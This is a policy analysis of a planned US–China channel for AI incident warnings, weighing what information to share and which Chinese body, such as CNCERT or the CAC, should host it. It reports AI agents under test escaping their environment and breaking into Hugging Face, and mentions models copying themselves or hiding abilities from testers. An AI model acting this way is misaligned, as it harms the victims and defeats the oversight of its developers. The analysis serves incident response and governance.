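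## What AI risk information can be shared with a partner that is only partly trusted?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel for these warnings as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Once it opens, American officials will write to a Chinese agency that, like CNCERT, may be competent and easy to reach, and some messages will be worth sending even though the agency probably could not keep them from its superiors.

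### What the sender risks and what the receiver can check

Suppose a recipient who uses a message properly prevents an amount of harm *B*, and one who misuses it causes an amount *L*. If the chance of misuse is *p*, sending the message does more good than harm on average when (1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*). For example, with invented numbers, misusing a phishing page's address might cause a ninth of the harm that proper use prevents, so the address would be worth sending to anyone less than 90% likely to misuse it. Misusing details of an unfixed flaw in the software that guards AI models might cause nine times the harm that proper use prevents, so the details would be worth sending only if the chance of misuse were below 10%.

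*L* should include only the harm that the message adds. If the sender is about to publish the information, or the other country's spies already have it, sending it adds little harm.

It also matters whether the receiver can check the warning. An agency that can confirm a warning with its own records can act on it without trusting the sender, and will soon notice if the sender makes things up.

| Information | What the sender could lose | What the receiver can check |
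|---|---|---|
| Notice that an incident is under way | Usually little, unless it tips off the attacker | Whether its own networks show similar activity |
| Indicators of compromise | Some ability to track the attacker, who may change tools | A great deal, by searching its records |
| Dangerous capabilities found in tests | Secrecy about what its best models can do | A lot for a released model, almost nothing for an unreleased one |
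| Unfixed software flaws | The security of its own systems until a fix comes out | Nearly everything, by testing the software |
| Details of stolen model weights | Control of the model, if the details lead to a copy | Whether a file matches, if the sender gives its hash |
| Safety methods | Sometimes part of its technical lead | Most claims, by trying the method |

A partner can easily check a report of an unfixed flaw by reproducing it, but anyone who can reproduce the flaw can also exploit it, so such reports are very dangerous to share. The sender could wait until the flaw is fixed before sharing it, or advise companies to switch off a feature without explaining why, though a skilled reader could take even that advice as a hint about where to look.

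Stolen *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, pose a harder problem because whoever has them can run the model. A government could share a hash of the stolen file, which would let others recognise a copy without giving them one, but a thief can change the hash by converting the file to another format. The government could also say which server holds the copy so that the host can take it down, but the recipient might download the model first. Sharing the location adds little risk if the thieves have already posted the model on a public site. If a single gang is keeping it on a rented server in China, however, telling CNCERT where it is could give the Chinese state an advanced American model. The government could instead ask for the server to be disconnected without saying what is on it, but CNCERT would then have to trust that the request was justified.

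### How safety institutes might share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, offers a more detailed way to sort information. The paper covers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should tell an international network of similar institutes. China was not a founding member of the network.

Thurnherr asks two questions about information that would be useful to share: whether it includes a company's proprietary secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. If both answers are no, she calls the information "No Brainers", and the institutes should share it by default. If either answer is yes, it is "High Trust" information, which the institutes should keep from the network but might share with a close ally. Everything else falls into a "Gray Area",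 where the institutes should decide case by case.

The "No Brainers" include definitions of AI incidents, standards for testing models and managing risk, and lessons about running an institute. Most of these would be safe to share with China too. Some are already public, such as Inspect, the British institute's open-source software for testing models. Shared definitions would be especially useful for an incident channel because the two sides could agree on them before anything goes wrong.

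The "Gray Area" category applies less well to China. It includes forecasts of what future models will be able to do, early safety research, and detailed methods for testing dangerous capabilities. Thurnherr's second question is about information leaking to a competing state, but an agency of that state would receive the information directly. Most of this category should therefore count as "High Trust" information for China, apart from results that the institutes or companies have already published.

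Thurnherr's "High Trust" category covers model weights, access to unreleased models and pre-release test results. It also covers reports of cyberattacks on leading AI companies, because the details could help other attackers. This is a problem for an incident channel, which would exist largely to carry such reports. She says the institutes could share less detailed versions. She was also considering slower benefits, such as consensus and stronger institutes, while a warning during an attack might prevent serious harm within hours. In the formula, this makes *B* much larger, which can justify sending a brief report that would not be worth the risk at other times.

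Experts disagree about whether rivals can share safety methods without also helping each other improve performance. The 2023 workshop behind *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) treated safety research as separate from performance research, so that rivals could cooperate on safety and keep their performance research to themselves. Thurnherr is more doubtful, because a safer model is often a more reliable one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which improved both safety and performance. It also warns that joint work could expose sensitive information, help a rival catch up, or let one side hide a backdoor in shared software.

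The doubters have the better argument, but it applies to some methods more than others. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) may be particularly suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. They also cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. By the same reasoning, a method for stopping a model from copying itself might be worth giving to China if it reveals little about how to build the model.

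### Where the CERT model fits and where it fails

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for users around the world. Much of the response would be familiar to any CERT. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company removed the intruder, replaced stolen credentials, extracted indicators of compromise and advised users to change their access tokens. A national team could have passed that advice abroad in the usual way.

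It is less clear that anyone had to tell the authorities. California, New York and Illinois have laws on reporting "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They think the Hugging Face intrusion arguably falls outside all four.

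GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds common ground between the two countries, since Chinese rules and some American state laws both call for quick reports of serious incidents. The two may have less in common than this suggests. GCSP lists the theft of model weights among the events that California's law covers, but *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law covers a theft only if death, injury or property damage results, so a warning would come late.

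There is no agreed scale of severity either. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten cases. They escalated five, marked two for a lesser alert and discarded three. Two of the five escalated cases, sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, did not reach level 4 on a five-level scale in any category of harm, although regulators treated them as severe. A CERT can count infected computers, but nobody has a comparable unit for emotional dependence on a chatbot.

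For the most dangerous events, Gomez and colleagues borrow a rule from public health: countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, without waiting to see how far it spreads. Their AI equivalents are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Washington and Beijing would probably find it easier to agree on a short list like this than on a complete scale.

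Fewer people can also observe AI incidents. Anyone can open a phishing page, but often only the developer can see what a model does in a test, and the developer may not notice a problem. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own models were involved, according to its technical report. On 25 September, outside researchers published a reconstruction of the agents' activity, according to the AI Incident Database. The reconstruction is useful for learning lessons but came far too late to serve as a warning.

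A government can only pass on what companies tell it. In the Hugging Face case, what the government learned depended on voluntary disclosure, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien). Two days after OpenAI's public announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had told the White House or federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked better sharing of incidents and threats as the second most important task in AI security, after a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI companies.

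Even less public information may be available from the Chinese side. AI Imperative 2030's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty American and Chinese companies and found that 60% of the American ones published detailed information on novel risks, while none of the Chinese ones did. The review takes an openly wary stance on China and is a year old, but if it is still roughly right, American officials would have little public information to check a Chinese notice against. Lim and Kok also point out that the proposed alert system has no role for private companies.

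CERTs have less experience with incidents that reveal a country's capabilities. A report that criminals hacked a bank reveals almost nothing about how advanced the bank's country is, but Beijing would learn a good deal about American AI from a report that an unreleased American model broke into another company without instructions. Shoker and colleagues note that states are often reluctant to enter security agreements that expose their capabilities. States may therefore be slowest to report the incidents that other countries most need to know about.

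### The channel that IAPS proposed

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research institute, published a provisional design for a channel between the United States and China. It would be bilateral because the two countries lead in advanced AI and two parties can agree faster than twenty. It would be voluntary, with no enforceable duties. It would carry technical facts about dangers that both sides share, such as malfunctions, misuse by criminals, theft by third parties and loss of control. Civilian agencies would host the channel, and officials would use it regularly between emergencies.

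Three tiers would determine when and how each side uses the channel. The design draws on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and presented in NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). *Information sharing* is a continuous exchange of knowledge that helps prevent incidents. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying an authority after an incident, and *incident response* is containing it. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" suggests a legal duty.

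The Forum also warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. China's 48-hour rule on software flaws would create such a duty if CNCERT gave a Chinese company details of a flaw in its product. Routine exchanges should therefore leave out unfixed flaws, even if that information might be useful.

Voluntary sharing makes the channel easier to agree on but less reliable, because either government could stay silent about an embarrassing incident without breaking a promise. Elmgren and Koh rely on both sides believing that they face similar risks, which gives each a reason to take part but not necessarily to disclose such incidents.

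Their definition of an incident may also be too narrow. It covers a discrete event that endangers life or property and "requires an urgent large-scale response". The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, and the company contained it, so it might not qualify. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, a developer's loss of control leads to immediate escalation even if no harm has occurred. The two governments need to settle this difference in advance, or one may mistake the other's silence for concealment.

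*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a follow-up IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue that would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Participants would include company representatives and cybersecurity officials from the military and civilian agencies. The reviews could do the most to build trust, because each side could compare what the other said during an incident with what it later learned.

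### When nobody knows whether a state is responsible

Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel and send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere. This makes sense once investigators know who was responsible. Gomez and colleagues would escalate such cases too, and their first test case was a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI. But an accusation of spying would probably end technical discussion of anything else.

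Early in an incident, investigators may not know who caused it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the meantime, American officials had a reason to suspect China. Covino and colleagues recall that in November 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to carry out most of its operations. If suspicion were enough to close the channel, nobody would have sent a notice about what turned out to be an accident in an American laboratory.

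The word "clearly" should therefore be decisive, and the channel should stay open while the culprit is unknown. The sender can limit the risk by starting with what an attacker would already know. If a Chinese agency had run the attack on Hugging Face, it would have known which addresses it used and when. Before 16 July, a notice might have revealed that the company had detected the attack. After that, the company's own announcement had already revealed this, so a short notice would have added very little.

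Sharing becomes harder if investigators blame the partner's government midway through an incident. If Washington sent daily updates on an intrusion and then stopped, Beijing would infer that it had become a suspect. It would be better for the two sides to agree beforehand to keep sending the facts that victims need until the incident is over, and to make any accusation through diplomats. The updates would occasionally help a guilty government judge whether its hackers still had access, so they should not describe how the defenders are monitoring the hackers.

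A government could also use the exclusion to avoid discussing one of its companies, by declaring the matter a dispute between states. In the distillation case, American agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing, and the IAPS design leaves unclear whether awareness would be enough to exclude an incident from the channel. A narrower rule would exclude an incident only when one government formally accuses the other of ordering it.

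### A first notice about Hugging Face

China had a practical interest in the intrusion because Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face, and the same agents might have attacked a Chinese platform next. The following is a hypothetical first notice from the American end of the channel. It uses what Hugging Face had made public by 16 July and assumes that the company had also privately given American officials a list of network addresses the intruder used.

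> This is our first notice, dated 16 July 2026, and we expect to correct it. An autonomous AI agent system has broken into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The company says it has removed the intruder, which reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. It has found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, but is still checking whether the intruder reached customers' data. We do not know which AI model the agents used, who ran them, or whether they have attacked anyone else. This notice does not accuse any government. Please ask organisations in China that use Hugging Face to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Please also ask major AI platforms to search their records for the attached network addresses, and tell us within 24 hours if they find a match. You may share this notice only with those organisations and platforms.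 We will send an update by this time tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

CNCERT could have checked several parts of this notice within hours. It could have read Hugging Face's announcement and asked Chinese companies to look for unfamiliar activity in their accounts. Platforms could have searched for the addresses, although finding no matches would not have shown that the notice was false. Anyone with an older copy of a public model could have tested the tampering claim, one file at a time, by comparing the copy's hash with that of the online version.

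CNCERT would have had to take the rest on trust, including the claim that the intruder was an AI system and not a team of people. Hugging Face based its analysis on a log of more than 17,000 events, using GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, after the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its requests. Chinese analysts could have repeated the analysis with the same model if they had had the log, but the log contained references to credentials, and Hugging Face kept it on its own systems. CNCERT also had no way to confirm that the intruder was gone, or that American officials really did not know who had sent it.

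The second notice would have been harder to write. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unexpected behaviour by its agents. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies established a likely link within a day by comparing records that neither could fully interpret alone. If they had compared records on 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch, they might have found the link three days sooner.

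An honest update to Beijing on 20 July would have disclosed that an American company's models, one of them unreleased, had probably carried out the attack during a test. Such an embarrassing disclosure would have been good evidence of candour. It would also have revealed what an unreleased model could do, though only a day before OpenAI made this public. CNCERT could not have checked whether OpenAI had intended the attack or had really stopped the models.

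Even an honest sender would have made mistakes in early notices about this incident. By 23 July staff at OpenAI had reported shutting down all work that used that family of unreleased models, but on 29 July the company found and shut down another version. Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the intrusion lasted and, on 30 July, its statements about third parties, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A suspicious receiver could mistake such changes for deceit. The two governments should agree beforehand that early notices will contain errors, and number each version so that corrections are easy to follow.

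If a Chinese company's agents had broken into Hugging Face instead, CNCERT or another Chinese agency would have had to send the second notice. The Americans could have checked part of it, because Hugging Face would have held half the evidence. Hugging Face could have asked which of its credentials the Chinese company had found, then compared that list with the credentials it had already replaced.

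## Which Chinese body should receive and send AI warnings?

The hypothetical notice about Hugging Face went to CNCERT, but by mid-November 2026 neither government had said publicly who would staff the real channel. Choosing a Chinese body is hard because most of the people in Beijing who could understand a technical warning lack the authority to decide how to respond.

### What the two governments agreed

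China's Foreign Ministry was the first to announce the AI dialogue. On 19 May its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By September, trade officials were handling the subject. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed it when they met in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned the discussion in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Four days after the meeting, China's Commerce Ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

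On the same day, a New York Times reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China had agreed to an emergency line for AI incidents, as Bessent had said. Guo did not confirm it and referred the reporter to the Chinese authorities in charge, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). His answer suggests that the Foreign Ministry was not in charge of the channel, though spokespeople also often avoid announcing a summit's results early.

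The White House published the American text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which are nearly identical. In each, the two countries create a dialogue on risks and benefits, promise another exchange in or by November, and agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, with one sentence on each commitment.

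The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. For now the two terms seem to mean the same thing. If American officials later reserve "SI" for the most advanced systems, the two sides could disagree about whether the channel covers an incident with a less advanced model.

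The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). So the AI channel may not need to carry military messages, though neither text separates the two.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the meeting as warm but said it left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

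The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A remark in a television interview is a poor basis for a procedure that duty officers have to follow.

### What they have not published

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public documents still did not show who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Nothing published since seems to settle these points.

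*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that no Chinese body had clearly taken on the hotline by late September, and that the two sides had not settled who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. The columnist writes that China wanted reciprocity, so that Washington could not set the threshold alone. The columnist doesn't name a source for this, but it fits what the two governments have left out of their texts.

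The column also retells a CNN report from 18 September about a near miss that spring. An American military intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The columnist suggests that the story led to the AI talks two days later. The governments had been planning such talks since May, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

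The case still matters for choosing a host because it was an AI incident by almost any definition and CNCERT couldn't have done anything about it. If the boarding had gone ahead, an American officer would have needed to reach someone who could speak to the Chinese navy within minutes.

### CNCERT's work on AI

CNCERT's best-known work on AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued the first version in September 2024 and, a year later, published version 2.0 with CNCERT under the CAC's guidance. The new version has a system for grading risks and covers the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the US and Chinese AI bureaucracies, describes it as the closest thing China has to an official list of risks from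 the most advanced models.

The 2024 version warned that future AI systems might acquire outside resources by themselves, copy themselves and try to take power from humans. Version 2.0 made preventing such loss of control one of its governing principles. This would help a warning channel, because an American notice about a model copying itself would describe a danger that CNCERT had already publicly acknowledged.

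The first version of the framework called for developers and service providers to report risks and share information about them, and for emergency plans and drills. This advice is non-binding and meant for use inside China, and it does not include a procedure for warning a foreign government.

TC260 is turning the framework's list of risks into technical standards, many of them through a new working group on AI safety and security. Sheehan expects this group to become important to how Chinese officials understand the most advanced models. TC260 has also written guidance for companies on emergencies involving generative AI services.

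China's 2025 national emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Karson and Koh note that Xi has repeatedly called for risk warning and emergency response systems. They do not mention a role for CNCERT in the plan. CNCERT would be a natural choice for the technical work, since the CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, already direct companies to its hotline and website.

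### Can CNCERT test a model or investigate an AI incident?

In 2025, according to Chinese state media, CNCERT invited outside researchers to look for security flaws in 15 AI models and applications from ten Chinese companies. They found 281 flaws, 177 of them specific to large language models. This is good evidence that CNCERT can recruit skilled testers and get Chinese AI companies to cooperate.

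But the researchers were attacking products already available to the public. Testing whether an unreleased model deceives its developer, or could help someone make a pathogen, takes different skills and much closer access. CNCERT also supports the CAC's registration system, which requires developers to pass a security assessment before they release a generative AI service. For most of the past five years that system dealt mainly with political content, according to Sheehan, and the CAC and the bodies under it have widened their attention to other risks only in the last two years or so.

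CNCERT has no public record of investigating an AI model that acted against its developer's wishes. If a Chinese company's agents broke out of a test as OpenAI's did in July, CNCERT could probably handle the network side well. It could collect logs from the victims, trace the servers and have stolen credentials cancelled. But it would have to rely on the company to explain why the agents left the test or to confirm that no other copy was running.

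Other Chinese bodies have a similar problem. The Asia Society finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the most capable AI models. It adds that Chinese testers seem less embedded in the leading companies than American government testers are. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other institutes are building expertise, but they cannot order a company to hand over its records.

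### The candidates

Five other bodies could plausibly receive and send AI warnings for China, or share that work. The CAC writes and enforces most of China's binding AI rules. The Foreign Ministry represents China in AI diplomacy, and the head of its arms control department is also its coordinator for AI affairs. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, has apparently coordinated AI policy across ministries since ChatGPT's release, though nobody has made that role public.

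The other two bodies are closer to research. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, not an agency. CAICT, a research academy under MIIT and a member of CnAISDA, writes standards and tests AI systems.

The table compares all six on the five tests and on political access. Many of the entries are judgements from thin evidence.

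| Body | Competence | Candour | Discretion | Independence | Reachability | Political access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNCERT | Strong on networks, limited on AI models | No known disclosure that embarrassed Beijing | Poor for unfixed software flaws | Low | Best: staffed day and night, known abroad | Through the CAC |
| CAC | Good on regulation, relies on others for testing | Little record with foreigners | Passes information to other ministries | Low | Little practice with foreign officials | Very good |
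| Foreign Ministry | Little of its own | Defends the official line | Used to confidential diplomacy | Low | Good on ordinary days, poor in past crises | Moderate |
| NDRC | Strong on policy, weak on incidents | Unknown | Unknown | Low | No known duty desk | Very good, through He Lifeng |
| CnAISDA | Depends on its members | Some members publish research on risks | Hard to control across many members | Somewhat higher | No known duty desk | Informal |
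| CAICT | Good on testing and standards | Unknown | Answers to MIIT, which collects software flaws | Low | No known duty desk | Through MIIT |

The government bodies differ little in candour or independence, because all of them work under the Communist Party and none is known to have contradicted it over a security incident. CnAISDA's members are freer to talk to foreigners, which makes them useful to talk to at conferences, but a warning about an AI system attacking power stations needs to go to someone who can give orders.

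Access to leaders varies much more. According to Sheehan, Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs the Party commission above the CAC. For this reason, the Asia Society expects AI threat assessments that go through the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly. But the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, and the CAC spends much of its time controlling what people read, so it may be reluctant to let an embarrassing incident become known.

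The Foreign Ministry can reach any embassy, but it lacks the rank and budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the police. The NDRC is in a better position. He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart, used to run it, and a protégé of his runs it now. But the Asia Society finds that the NDRC's AI work is mostly about data centres and industrial policy.

### Who recommends whom

Sheehan, writing after the May summit, would have the CAC and the bodies under it handle any talks on testing and standards for advanced models, perhaps as a working group. He would have the NDRC lead the whole Chinese delegation, because it coordinates AI policy and has strong ties to He Lifeng. If the NDRC doesn't, he expects the Foreign Ministry's arms control department to lead. He mentions the Finance Ministry as a possible co-lead, since one of its vice-ministers reportedly helped Bessent set up the dialogue.

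Karson and Koh provisionally suggest the Foreign Ministry together with the relevant departments of the CAC instead, or the CAC as lead if a direct connection to technical experts matters most. They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels disrupt military channels more easily. They also think the CAC could pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain.

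The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Sheehan was choosing participants for talks, while Karson and Koh were choosing hosts for a warning channel. The NDRC's work of coordinating ministries is slow, but it is an advantage in talks, where a delegation can take weeks to agree on its position, whereas a warning channel needs somebody on duty. None of the three named CNCERT as the lead, although Sheehan counted it among the CAC's critical technical bodies.

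The Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over one or two years, with technical channels between expert bodies and political oversight above them. It doesn't pick a single host, but it advises Washington to get to know CnAISDA's members, since they are the most likely source of working-level expertise. Working with some of them would be legally awkward. In 2025, for example, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations.

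China and the United States held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, which also included the CAC and the NDRC. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The talks did not continue under the next American president. The Asia Society says this was mainly because neither side was led by an institution with technical capacity and authority over advanced models. But a new president might have dropped the talks whoever had led them.

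### The American end is unsettled too

A Chinese official could reasonably ask who in Washington would answer. Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States because it came out of the trade negotiations that Trump had given him. But the Treasury does not normally have a major role in AI policy, and the Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate the many agencies that want to take part.

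The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the US government's largest group of people who can test advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate their models, but these arrangements are voluntary and CAISI can't stop a release. CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public evaluation reports.

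An executive order that month added a classified process for testing whether new models have dangerous cyber capabilities. It encourages but doesn't require developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. Several agencies want to run the process, including the NSA, which has more influence than most of its rivals and which CNCERT accused of hacking the time centre.

| Task | Chinese candidates | American candidates |
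|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to do | He Lifeng with the NDRC; Foreign Ministry | Treasury; State Department |
| Regulating AI companies | CAC | No single agency |
| Testing models | CAICT and other members of CnAISDA | CAISI; Energy Department for nuclear risks |
| Containing network incidents | CNCERT | CISA |

Karson and Koh propose that the State Department lead, with support from CAISI. The department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices with Russia. The center's director is a diplomat, and the deputy is a serving military officer. An AI version could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. This design is sensible because one office would have both the authority to reply and the knowledge to understand the message. There is no sign that Bessent has adopted it.

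If CAISI's testers wrote to the Foreign Ministry, or American diplomats wrote to CNCERT, the recipients would be unable to answer. Governments can avoid this by listing which offices should contact each other for each task, much as the rows of the table do.

### The case for CNCERT as a technical desk

CNCERT's best role is to work under a political lead agency. Every American notice would go to both bodies at once. A duty officer at CNCERT would check the technical details and contact the Chinese companies concerned. Meanwhile, an official at the lead agency would decide whether to inform China's leaders and would approve any reply that went beyond technical facts.

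CNCERT could do its half of the work faster than the other candidates. It has staff on duty around the clock, holds drills with foreign teams, and knows the network operators and cloud companies that would have to act. In many AI incidents, the first hours would be spent on ordinary network tasks. If a stolen model were running on rented servers, or an agent were attacking websites autonomously, someone would have to find the machines and get them disconnected. That would require contacts at the hosting company, however skilled the responders were at evaluating models.

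Another advantage of CNCERT is that it could use the line regularly. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. The Foreign Ministry and the NDRC would have little to send over an incident line in a quiet month, whereas CNCERT and CISA could exchange phishing reports and malicious addresses every week. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also suggests starting small, with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

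CNCERT's lack of independence counts less against it because Chinese superiors could see an American message to the CAC, the NDRC or CAICT just as easily, and the MSS could ask any of these bodies for help. Excluding CNCERT would therefore remove the most practised responders without making the message more confidential, unless the message concerned an unfixed software flaw. CNCERT is weak at testing models, but this matters less if the desk has experts from the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT on call.

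### The case against

Extra steps can delay a warning in an emergency. A warning might have to pass from CNCERT's duty officer to CNCERT's leadership, then to the CAC, then to Cai Qi's office and finally to the leaders who must decide. If each of these four hand-overs has a 90% chance of happening promptly (an invented figure), the warning arrives promptly only 66% of the time. Sending a second copy through the political lead, with the same odds, would raise the chance that at least one arrives promptly to 88%. That figure assumes the delays are unrelated, but in a real crisis both agencies would probably be waiting for the same leaders to settle their position.

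Sending warnings to two bodies can also create confusion. If CNCERT confirmed that a Chinese server was involved while the Foreign Ministry was still denying it, each would have a reason to blame the other, and CNCERT's officers might stop confirming anything. The rules would have to let CNCERT acknowledge technical facts without seeking approval for each one, and Beijing may never agree to that.

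A more basic objection is that CNCERT would be best at handling the incidents that least need a new channel. It already has contact details for CISA and receives reports of malicious servers. A special channel is for incidents that CERTs don't handle, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers or gives a terrorist a recipe for a pathogen. CNCERT would have to ask scientists elsewhere about biological weapons. For AI systems that can find software flaws, it might well have to ask the MSS, which Sheehan says is involved in testing for that ability.

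If CNCERT replied to a warning by asking for the model or its test results, American officials who remember its reports on the NSA might suspect it of gathering intelligence, even if it only wanted to check the claim. Chinese researchers have argued that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model itself, and the Asia Society warns that Washington can easily read this as pressure for access to sensitive technology.

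Sending warnings out of China would be harder for CNCERT than receiving them. A Chinese developer whose model had misbehaved would first have to tell the government. It might prefer to tell the CAC, which decides whether its products can stay on the market, or MIIT, which supports its industry, so CNCERT might hear late or not at all. Even if CNCERT knew about a failure at a leading Chinese company, it could hardly tell Washington without approval from its superiors.

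These objections rule out CNCERT as the sole or lead host, but it could still have a limited role. The CAC would make a better formal host for technical notices, with CNCERT's duty officers handling them and a named model-testing institute supporting the officers. A political lead close to He Lifeng or in the Foreign Ministry should receive every notice at the same time. Someone close to He is the better choice while Bessent runs the American side, because the two men already deal with each other. However, the Foreign Ministry is more likely to keep its role if the trade talks break down.

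### Countries that already work with CNCERT

The answer is different for countries such as Laos and Kazakhstan. They have no companies training the most advanced models, so they would rarely hold secrets that Beijing could exploit, and their warnings would mostly be about AI systems they had bought or downloaded, many of them Chinese. According to Huxiu, by September 2026 Chinese models were handling about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models.

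Suppose a hospital in Vientiane finds that a Chinese model has started sending patients' records to an unknown server. CNCERT would be the best first contact for Laos's national team. The two teams already work together through CNCERT's arrangement with ASEAN, and CNCERT can reach the developer and the company hosting the server. The Lao team's warning would reveal little of value to a spy as long as it left out the records. The team would also have no easy way to reach He Lifeng or Cai Qi instead.

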